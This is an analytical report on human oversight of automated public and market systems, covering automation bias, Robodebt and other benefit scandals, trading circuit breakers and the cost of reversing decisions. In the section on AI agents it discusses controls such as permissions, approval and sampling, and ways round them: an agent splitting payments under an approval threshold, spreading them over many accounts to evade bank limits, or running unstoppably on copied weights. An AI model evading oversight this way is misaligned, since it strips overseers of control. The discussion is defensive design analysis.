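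Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who studied public decisions in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants deferred to the algorithm no more than to the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

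The second experiment, with 904 participants, varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A reviewer who does this is worse than one who decides at random, because the errors that get through fall mainly on people who already face prejudice.

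The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspect had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but if so, officials could become more prone to both biases as memories of the scandal fade.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. It added up points from 24 questions on matters such as age, education and the main reason for registering. People in the third profile lost access to the regular programmes of training and subsidised work. Staff could change the profile, but they had to give a reason for doing so, while accepting it required none.

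Staff at Polish job centres changed fewer than 4 per cent of the profiles, according to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025). AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the figure at just under 1 per cent, based on early statistics. It says staff mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, so staff did not leave the profiles unchanged because they liked the program.

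The low rate of changes is unlikely to mean that the program was nearly always right. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had adjusted the scoring formula to put about 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70 per cent for the second profile and 15 per cent for each of the others. It did no statistical analysis of what unemployed people needed. A clerk dealing with one claimant at a time had no way of noticing this. It became known because a campaign group won access to the formula in court and researchers later obtained the ministry's internal documents.

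The official rate also misses some of the resistance, because some staff altered the answers they typed in so that the program would produce the profile they wanted. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes this as working around the system without openly correcting it. It may have helped individual claimants, but it made the program look more accurate in the ministry's records than it was.

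### Why staff in Allegheny County caught errors

The best-known case of successful oversight comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Staff use the score, along with other information, to decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores without the staff knowing.

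Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff had done. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges the study as an exception and says that staff overrode many of the errors. The study shows that staff could spot a miscalculated score, but not that they could spot a case where the tool was working properly and still misjudged a family, which is probably harder.

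| | Allegheny County | Polish job centres | European experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers knew that the program did not | Details of the report about the child | Whatever the claimant said beyond the set answers | Nothing |
| What it took to disagree | A supervisor's approval in some cases | A justification, and the risk of trouble with supervisors | Nothing |
| What reviewers did | Resisted many faulty scores | Changed under 4 per cent of profiles | Followed fair and biased advice equally |

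The European researchers deliberately gave their participants the same facts about each applicant as the program had, so a participant who doubted the advice could only weigh those facts differently. In Allegheny County, a worker who had just read a report of a serious injury had a good reason to distrust a low score. Independent information therefore looks necessary for catching errors, but it doesn't seem to be sufficient. In Poland, clerks met the claimants and still rarely overruled the program, because they had little time and disagreeing was risky for them.

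Nobody has tested this explanation by varying one condition at a time across the three settings. But it fits *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system that traces the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professional standards and technology as well as to the reviewer's psychology. Experience alone does not seem to be enough for good oversight. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

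An agency can ask officials to record a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's score, which according to Green has improved results in experiments. It can require a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, so that agreeing is no longer the easier option. It can also plant known errors among the cases and measure how many the reviewers find, which would give a regulator much better evidence that oversight is "meaningful" than a reviewer's job title does.

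### The cost of reviewing everything

The number of cases limits what even a fairly good reviewer can do. Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 automated decisions a year, 5 per cent of them wrong, and officials spend five minutes on each decision and catch 30 per cent of the errors. They would spend about 83,000 hours a year on review and still miss 35,000 of the 50,000 errors.

- Time: 1,000,000 × 5 minutes = 5,000,000 minutes, or about 83,000 hours.
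- Wrong decisions: 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000.
- Errors caught: 50,000 × 0.30 = 15,000.
- Errors left: 50,000 − 15,000 = 35,000.

If a full-time official works 1,600 hours a year, the agency needs 52 officials, who spend about five and a half hours reviewing cases for each error they catch. The agency could get the same result without reviewers by cutting the algorithm's error rate from 5 to 3.5 per cent.

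The calculation also overstates the benefit of review, because it assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they wrongly overturn just 2 per cent of the 950,000 correct ones, they create 19,000 new errors while removing 15,000. The agency would then have 54,000 wrong decisions, compared with 50,000 without any reviewers. With these figures, review reduces errors only if officials wrongly overturn less than about 1.6 per cent of the correct decisions. Green found that people tend to override algorithms in harmful ways, so a high override rate can look like vigorous oversight and still make the results worse.

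The agency might catch more errors by reviewing fewer cases for longer. Suppose it can identify 100,000 decisions that contain 60 per cent of the errors, perhaps by looking for conflicting records or claimants who could lose a home. The same 83,000 hours would allow 50 minutes for each, enough to telephone the claimant. If officials catch 80 per cent of the errors in this group, they find 24,000 instead of 15,000. But 20,000 people with wrong decisions would get no review, so they would need an easy way to ask for one. Green warns that a right to request review puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom won't know they have the right.

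### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer's ability can also decline over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that people maintain their expertise by doing the work, which they stop doing once an AI system does it. A lawyer who checks AI-drafted contracts for two years may get worse at noticing a missing clause. If so, oversight could weaken as the system improves, because the reviewer gets less practice and sees fewer errors.

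The article does not measure this loss, but a 2025 study of colonoscopies in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* did. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

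A fall of six percentage points within months is large, especially among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and the clinics did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall. Nobody has yet shown a similar loss among benefit officials, whose work depends less on quick visual attention.

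The World Economic Forum article recommends that professionals regularly work without the system, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. The colonoscopy study casts some doubt on this, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations unaided and their results fell anyway. Practice may need feedback to be useful. A welfare agency could hide the score in one case in twenty, have an official decide alone, and then compare both the decision and the score with a careful third review. This would keep officials in practice and show the agency whether they could still do the job if it had to switch the algorithm off.

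### Agents that take thousands of steps

The figure of five minutes per decision assumes that there is a distinct decision to review, but an AI agent's work is spread across many small steps. Suppose the ministry agent that maintains supplier records takes 4,000 steps a day, such as opening files, searching registers and editing fields. If an official spent 30 seconds approving each step, approving a day's work would take more than 33 hours. The official would probably soon start approving steps without reading them, since nearly all would be harmless.

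Reading each step carefully might not help much either, because the harm can come from the sequence. Opening a personnel file, copying a paragraph and sending an email are all ordinary steps for an agent, but together they may leak someone's medical history. An official who sees these steps one at a time, among thousands of others, has little chance of noticing that they are connected.

A more workable arrangement limits what the agent can do and reserves human attention for the steps where it matters. It has three parts, illustrated here with invented numbers.

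**Bounded permissions.** The ministry gives the agent an account that can read and edit supplier records but cannot make payments, open personnel files or send email outside the ministry. The account allows at most 600 edits an hour, and the database keeps the old version of every record. The database and the account system have to enforce these limits, since the agent might not follow an instruction. Enforcing them this way makes the leak in the example above impossible, even when no one is watching the agent.

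**Approval for irreversible steps.** Changing a supplier's bank details could send public money to a thief who will move it on within hours. The agent may therefore only propose such a change, and an official must approve it. The official telephones the supplier on a number already on file and so, like the staff in Allegheny County, has information that did not come from the agent. At ten minutes each, twelve proposals a day would take two hours to approve.

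**Sampling.** Officials check a random 1 per cent of the remaining steps, about 40 a day, together with the steps before and after each one. If 20 of the agent's 4,000 daily steps are wrong edits, the chance that a day's sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent. Over ten working days, the chance rises to about 87 per cent. Sampling will probably reveal a recurring fault within two weeks, provided that the officials can recognise a wrong edit. It would most likely miss a single disastrous step, so it cannot replace approval for irreversible steps. The ministry could also have another AI system check every step, if it had grounds to trust that system.

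With saved versions and hourly limits in place, finding an ordinary wrong edit within two weeks may be soon enough. Officials don't have that long to catch a wrong change to a bank account, so they decide before the agent acts.

The arrangement depends on someone other than the agent sorting the steps correctly. Some actions look reversible but are not. An official can delete a document published by mistake, but not the copies that other people have made. Small actions can also add up. If the ministry later lets the agent pay invoices and requires approval only above €5,000, the agent could make 300 payments of €4,000 and spend €1.2 million without approval. The limit has to apply to the running total as well as to each payment.

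## Stopping trading algorithms that act faster than people

Stock exchanges have relied on automatic limits for decades. No official could approve a trading program's orders one at a time, so regulators and exchanges decide in advance when a computer must reject an order or stop trading.

### From a single order to the whole market

If a faulty program at an American broker starts selling huge numbers of one company's shares, the broker's own systems should be the first to block it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to stop orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also stop orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.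 According to JD Supra, a legal news site, these checks must be automatic and happen before the trade.

If the orders get through anyway, the exchange sets a price band for that stock based on its average price over the previous five minutes, and blocks trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that stock for five minutes while the rest of the market continues.

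A circuit breaker halts the whole market after a fall of a fixed size. The American version measures the fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent stops all share trading for 15 minutes, 13 per cent stops it for another 15, and 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

South Korea's circuit breakers trigger when the market falls by 8, 15 and 20 per cent. The country also has "sidecars", which temporarily restrict only program trading when the futures market is volatile, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

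The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires trading firms to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator ESMA, clarifies that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order, though the firm does not need a single button. The kill function cannot undo completed trades, and if a person has to make the decision, it may come too late.

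### The Flash Crash

American regulators added the price bands and tightened the market-wide halts because of what happened on 6 May 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, reproduce the official account of that afternoon (New York time):

- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
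- **2:32 to 2:45.** The program sells about 35,000 contracts as the price falls.
- **2:45:28.** Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The futures exchange, CME, automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to recover.
- **2:40 to 3:00.** Some individual shares keep falling. More than 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40.
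- **3:08.** The E-mini is almost back to where it started.

The selling program was dangerous because it sold a fixed share of trading volume. Volume rises in a panic, so such a program sells faster just as buyers disappear. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse by competing with slower traders for the last few buy orders.

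The futures market halted trading in time, but the share market did not. The E-mini took 13 minutes to fall 5.1 per cent, which might have given an alert official time to notice. But it dropped 12.75 points in the final half-second, and only a rule set in advance could act that quickly. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete them, according to the IFM (2011), which gave buyers a moment to return. The low point coincided with the pause, though buyers might have returned anyway.

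The share market also had a circuit breaker, but it required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 per cent. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because under the rules at the time the 10 per cent halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m., and the fund began selling at 2:32.

Many investors escaped losses only because the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades (PLANSPONSOR, *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*). Cancellation gave the exchanges more time to intervene, but the cutoff was a price error of 60 per cent, so someone whose shares had sold for 55 per cent too little had to accept the loss. Total losses are hard to estimate because prices recovered quickly and each seller's loss was a buyer's gain.

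### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), one of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The system still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter this function used to detect when an order was complete, and never retested the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers.

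On 1 August 2012 the mistake unfolded as follows:

- **8:01 a.m.** An internal system begins sending staff e-mails that name the old function and report an error. It sends 97 before the market opens. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acts on them.
- **9:30.** The market opens. The eighth server sends order after order for customers whose requests Knight has already filled. Senior staff see large positions building up in a holding account but cannot quickly tell where they come from.
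- **9:30 to about 10:15.** Technicians look for the fault while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then develop the same fault.
- **About 10:15.** The orders stop. Knight has turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It has bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. If the firm could have borne a loss of $50 million (an invented figure), its intervention window would have been about five minutes. Staff noticed the positions quickly, and disconnecting the system could have been quick too. They spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do, because Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. The firm also had 89 minutes' warning from the e-mails before any harm began.

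The most obvious missing check was a comparison between the orders entering the system and those leaving it. Knight also had no automatic link between its capital limits and its orders, so no computer enforced the holding account's $2 million limit. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so enforcing that limit would have stopped the trading in about one second. A limit that tight might have interrupted normal business, since the account held other positions too. But even a $200 million limit would have stopped the trading within a minute and a half, and at the same rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $14 million.

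A market-wide halt could not have stopped Knight's trading, because its purchases and sales were nearly equal and would largely have cancelled out in the index that triggers such a halt. Yet in 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

The Market Access Rule already applied to Knight. The firm's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but had not considered whether the order system might malfunction. The chief executive had to certify compliance every year, but certified in writing only that Knight had "processes" to comply. As with the hiring audits in New York, the paperwork depended on the organisation being checked. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when it accidentally traded on test data, and had fixed only that problem.

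Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The penalty was under 3 per cent of what the firm had already lost, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other brokers.

### The halts of March 2020

The revised American circuit breaker first halted trading during the market panic over COVID-19. The times and falls below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), written by representatives of the exchanges and large trading firms.

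| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Trading stopped in more than 9,000 stocks and other securities each time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The weak point was the futures exchange, where staff stopped trading manually after hearing about the halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. Everyone on the call was expecting a halt, so people probably can't do this much faster.

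It is less certain that the halts calmed the market. The Working Group found that price swings subsided after trading resumed, but its members were judging their own rules, and nobody knows what would have happened on those days without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tried to separate the effects of the halts from those of the panic. It found larger price swings and wider gaps between buying and selling prices just after reopening, but also more trading, especially buying of the worst-hit stocks. It concluded that the halts helped on balance.

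A halt does not remove the reason for selling. On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had halted. South Korea's main index triggered halts on two consecutive days in July 2026 as investors sold technology shares, and the second was at least the eighth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Further halts followed on 15 October (Silva, *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*, 2026) and 6 November (The Korea Herald, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

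### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker can help cause the fall it was supposed to interrupt, a problem economists call the magnet effect. A trader who expects trading to halt in ten minutes has a reason to sell now, and if enough traders do so, the price reaches the trigger sooner.

In a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, traders who fear being locked out by a halt trade earlier. Hui Chen and colleagues similarly found in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that a breaker can make prices more volatile and so more likely to trigger it. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by Huang and Wang in which traders can benefit from having to come to the market at the same time, which is roughly what happens when an auction follows a halt.

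On 4 January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early that day. On 7 January it closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the breaker, which had been in force for four trading days. An American advisory subcommittee later cited evidence from China that selling had intensified near the 7 per cent limit, and recommended raising the first American trigger from 7 to 10 per cent.

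The Working Group rejected that advice after March 2020. It pointed out that the S&P 500 had fallen 6.07 per cent on 11 March without reaching 7, and 12.2 per cent on 16 March without reaching 13. This is fairly weak evidence, because the index had fallen by 6 per cent on only five days since the price bands came in, and on four of those it went on to fall by 7. The magnet effect could explain those four falls, but so could very bad news. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent trigger, which the market has not approached under the current rules.

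The distance between triggers may matter more than their level. On 27 October 1997, American exchanges halted trading for half an hour when the Dow was down 4.5 per cent. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the index reached the second trigger, at about 7 per cent, which closed the market for the day. According to the Working Group, many people thought that the closeness of the two triggers and the threat of closure might have added to the selling. China's triggers were even closer together, and the second also ended the day. The current American triggers are at least six percentage points apart, and the second brings only another 15-minute pause, so traders have less reason to rush. These few episodes cannot prove that distance matters more, but it would explain why China's breaker failed so quickly while the current American one survived a worse month.

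### What automatic stops depend on

An exchange can halt a trading program without understanding it, because the exchange can stop matching orders. This works equally well on simple and sophisticated programs, but it depends on four conditions that are much harder to meet elsewhere.

| Condition | Stock market | Benefit-scoring rule | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known participants | Yes | Yes, once the agency has found its own systems | Often not |
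| A central venue the state can bind | The exchange | The agency's payment system | Only where the agent has to use one |
| A measurable trigger fixed in advance | A fall in price | The number of suspensions, but not of wrong ones | Spending or edits, but not most kinds of harm |
| Actions that someone can cancel | Some trades | Suspensions, but not evictions | Some changes, but not leaks |

Even markets meet these conditions imperfectly. Investigators can trace each futures trade to an account, but American prosecutors took almost five years to charge Navinder Sarao, a trader accused of manipulating the market around the time of the Flash Crash, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Knight had to honor most of its four million trades.

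A welfare agency could also build a circuit breaker. If its scoring rule normally suspends 50 claimants a day, the payment system could hold any suspensions beyond 200 until an official reviews them. This would catch a sudden fault like Knight's. It would miss a rule that had wrongly flagged part-time workers at a steady rate from the start, because a wrong suspension looks the same as a right one until somebody investigates. The breaker should stop the suspensions and let the payments continue, because investors can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a claimant may not be able to wait two weeks for rent money.

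Whether the state can stop an AI agent depends on where it runs. A ministry can largely meet the conditions for stopping its own agent, because it controls the agent's account and the database, and can restore old records. If a stranger runs an agent on copied weights, the state may not know that it exists, and the agent's actions don't pass through an exchange that could halt them. Shutting down a general-purpose AI system in that situation is much harder than halting a market.

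Most agents need a bank, a cloud provider or a public register to do anything expensive, and a government can require those institutions to enforce limits. For example, a bank could hold all further payments from any account that had sent more than €10,000 in an hour, without knowing whether a person or a program was sending them. A capable agent might get around this by spreading payments over many accounts, so the bank would need to know who controlled each one. Knight could not stop its own software within 45 minutes, even though the software was only malfunctioning, not evading limits.

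## Undoing wrong decisions made in large numbers

After the Flash Crash, American exchanges cancelled thousands of trades by applying a single rule about price. Governments have found it much harder to cancel decisions about people. Four public systems made so many wrong decisions that the authorities had to reverse them in bulk: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits system, Michigan's MiDAS software for detecting unemployment fraud, and the algorithm that graded English school-leavers in 2020. England reversed its grades in four days, but Australia, which stopped Robodebt in 2019, expects to still be paying compensation in 2028.

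### What the four systems did

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to find people whose benefits had been too high for their income. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme used tax office income figures for longer periods, often a year, and spread them evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 (invented and simplified figures). A casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and claims only while out of work.

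- Correct benefit: 13 fortnights × A$600 = A$7,800, which is what the worker received.
- Averaged income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.
- Benefit implied by the average: 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$175 a fortnight.
- Alleged debt: 13 × (600 − 175) = A$5,525.

The worker reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. An article on the tax policy website Austaxpolicy points out that averaging suits students particularly badly, because the tax year and the academic year do not line up.

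In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts raised against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government collected about A$751 million of this by cutting later benefits and taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts.

An algorithm was only part of the Dutch case. About 583,000 households received childcare benefit, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The benefits office used a risk model, developed in 2013, to choose which new or changed applications staff would check by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the authority later found discriminatory and unnecessary. The model was separate from SyRI, a fraud-detection system that a Dutch court stopped in 2020.

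Much of the damage came from how officials applied the law. If a parent had received €12,000 and paid €200 too little towards the childcare bill (invented figures), the office could reclaim the full €12,000. It also refused repayment plans to parents it suspected of intent or gross negligence. The model did not cancel anybody's benefit, and many parents got into trouble through separate fraud investigations.

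MiDAS searched old unemployment claims for signs of fraud. Much as Robodebt had, it wrongly assumed that people earned their wages evenly over a period, in this case across the weeks of a quarter. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer within about ten days, it could decide they had committed fraud and demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount. The state later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found 85 per cent of them wrong. It also found errors in 44 per cent of another 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part.

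England's algorithm replaced exams that the government had cancelled because of COVID-19. Schools gave Ofqual, the exams regulator, a predicted grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. For larger classes, the algorithm did not use the predicted grades. It estimated the class's spread of grades mainly from the school's past results, then assigned those grades in rank order. If the estimate included one fail in a class of 20, the student ranked last would fail, however good that student was. Teachers' generous predictions counted for more in small classes, which favoured private schools.

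| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | English exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | July 2015 | Risk model developed in 2013 | October 2013 | 13 August 2020 (A-level results) |
| First warning | Late 2014, from government lawyers | By 2016, from a childminding agency | By April 2015, from a lawsuit | July 2020, from a committee of MPs |
| Stopped | November 2019 | October 2019 (full reclaims), July 2020 (risk model) | August 2015 | 17 August 2020 |
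| Who forced the stop | Claimants who went to court | Parents, journalists, MPs, then the courts and the data protection authority | Claimants, a trade union and federal officials | Students, schools and MPs |
| Number affected | About 433,000 people | 43,753 recognised parents by the end of 2025 | About 44,000 false findings of fraud | About 280,000 A-level grades below the school's prediction |
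| Cost of repair | About A$751m in refunds, A$112m from a first settlement, up to A$548.5m from a second | €6.9bn by the end of 2025, €11.3bn budgeted in all | About US$21m in refunds and a US$20m settlement | No compensation scheme, but extra university places |
| State of repair in late 2026 | Fixed payments due by March 2027, individual ones from mid-2028 | Unlikely to finish by the target of end-2027 | Court approved the settlement in early 2024 | New grades issued in August 2020 |

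### Why the grades changed within days

In all four cases somebody raised the alarm early, so slow detection does not explain the difference. Beach recounts that lawyers in the social services department advised in late 2014, months before Robodebt began, that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by leaving out the word "averaging" and falsely stating that the method of assessing income would not change. The delay came almost entirely from the time it took to decide.

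The harm from the exam algorithm was unusually visible. Hundreds of thousands of students received their results on the same morning. Their schools could compare each grade with the one they had submitted, and about 39 per cent were lower. Newspapers could run front-page stories about top students from poor areas who had lost university places. Scotland had dropped a similar system two days earlier, which made England's harder to defend. Robodebt's letters, by contrast, went out over four years. The people who received them could not tell how many others had too, and might reasonably assume the mistake was their own.

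Students were also already organised. They had teachers, parents and classmates in the same position, and lawyers were preparing a court challenge within days. People accused of cheating on benefits are less likely to protest in public, especially when a minister has just promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", as Australia's did in 2015. In the Netherlands, two childcare businesses could see a pattern because they dealt with many of the families at once. A childminding agency in Eindhoven found in 2016 that the tax office was keeping a list of parents' second nationalities, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. A nursery in Almere complained that half of its parents had lost their benefit, nearly all of them of foreign origin.

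The benefit systems also made people prove their innocence. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, Robodebt treated the average as correct unless the recipient could explain the discrepancy, and its claims went back to the financial year 2010–11. Someone who received a letter in 2017 might therefore need payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier. The inquiry wrote that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

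People who challenged their debts often won, but each win applied only to their own case. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite many tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging and inquiries by several oversight bodies. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions and the department did not appeal them, so no higher court could set a precedent. The government changed course after Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the agency had taken, sued in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. It ended debts based only on averaging on 19 November 2019, the day a class action began, and conceded Amato's case eight days later.

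Money gave the agencies a reason to ignore the warnings. Australia's government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. The Dutch campaign against fraud had to recover enough money to cover its costs. In Michigan, the fund that received the penalties grew from a few million dollars to more than US$150 million. Superiors at the Dutch benefits office also did not follow legal advice from Sandra Palmen, a lawyer there who is now the minister responsible for the repairs. She wrote in 2017 that the office had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them.

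Ofqual also had a target, to keep the national spread of grades close to earlier years, but abandoning it cost the Treasury very little. Ending Robodebt meant losing the expected savings and refunding what the scheme had collected. Ofqual also faced a deadline from university admissions, since a correction in November would have been useless to most students. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Visibility alone is probably not enough to stop a scheme quickly, because Robodebt was national news by January 2017 and ran for almost three more years.

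### What a reversal requires

An agency that wants to reverse its decisions in bulk needs records that link each decision to its inputs. It also has to find everyone affected, and it needs the legal power to reopen their cases and the money to put things right.

England had by far the easiest task because Ofqual already held a school's predicted grade for every student. It issued this grade wherever it was higher than the algorithm's, and nobody had to apply. The predictions were not especially accurate, and using them raised the share of A-levels graded A or A* from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent in 2020. But the government preferred overly generous grades to ones that students regarded as arbitrary.

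Australia's records were good enough to sort people by how income averaging had affected them. The settlement distinguishes, for example, between people who paid something towards an unlawful debt and people who paid nothing. People whose debts were based on income figures they supplied themselves after a Robodebt letter receive nothing, however stressful the letter was.

The Dutch records are in a much worse state. An MP recalled in a parliamentary debate that in November 2019 a minister had promised parents their files within a month. More than six years later, some parents still did not have them (Tweede Kamer, *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt*, 2026). The government said that preparing a file took 91 days on average in 2025 and 45 days in early 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). In April 2026, the finance ministry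 told parliament about a closed archive of at least 64 million unsorted files (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). Nobody had searched it when the tax office supplied documents to the parliamentary inquiries into the scandal. In July, the ministry announced an outside commission on the archive (Ministerie van Financiën, *Datakluis*, 2026).

Finding the victims is also difficult. Nearly 70,000 Dutch parents applied for help, and the government gave each a quick first check and then a full assessment. The full assessment recognised 14,805 parents whom the first check had missed, about a third of all recognised victims.

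Australia required victims of its unlawful welfare debts to register for a settlement payment. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who had not registered by 6 March 2026 would lose the right to claim, though the court later accepted registrations until 15 May. About 125,000 people registered, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS, or 29 per cent of the 433,000 against whom the government raised unlawful debts. Some of the others may have decided that a small payment was not worth the trouble, but others have probably moved, died or stopped opening letters from the welfare agency. The government sent all these people demands without needing an application from them, so it could presumably send most of them payments in the same way.

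Legal finality protects people from endless litigation, but it can also make mistakes harder to correct. The first class action over Australia's scheme ended in 2021 with a settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. Before approving a larger settlement in June 2026, Beach had to set aside the old one, which was simple only because both sides agreed. In Michigan, many people learned of the fraud finding when the state seized their wages or tax refund, after the deadline to appeal had passed. The state argued that they had also sued too late. Those whose money had been seized recently enough won on that point in 2019, but the Michigan Supreme Court did not rule that they could seek damages until 2022.

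Compensation may need legal protection, because without special rules a payment could reduce someone's benefits or go towards their other debts to the government. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* sets out exemptions from both, with a tax exemption to follow.

Undoing wrong decisions usually costs more than the decisions brought in. Australia is refunding what Robodebt collected and will have paid up to A$660 million on top, excluding the cost of running the scheme. Most of the first settlement, which iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* values at A$1.8 billion, consisted of refunds and cancelled debts that people had never owed. Up to A$60 million of the second settlement will go on administration, or about A$1 for every A$8 of compensation.

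The Dutch operation had cost €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, or about €158,000 for each recognised parent. The average parent had received about €40,400 after the full assessment. The difference paid for, among other things, clearing debts and helping children and former partners. Courts had ordered the recovery agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a deadline, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. When it misses one, it often owes the parent a penalty, which adds to the cost.

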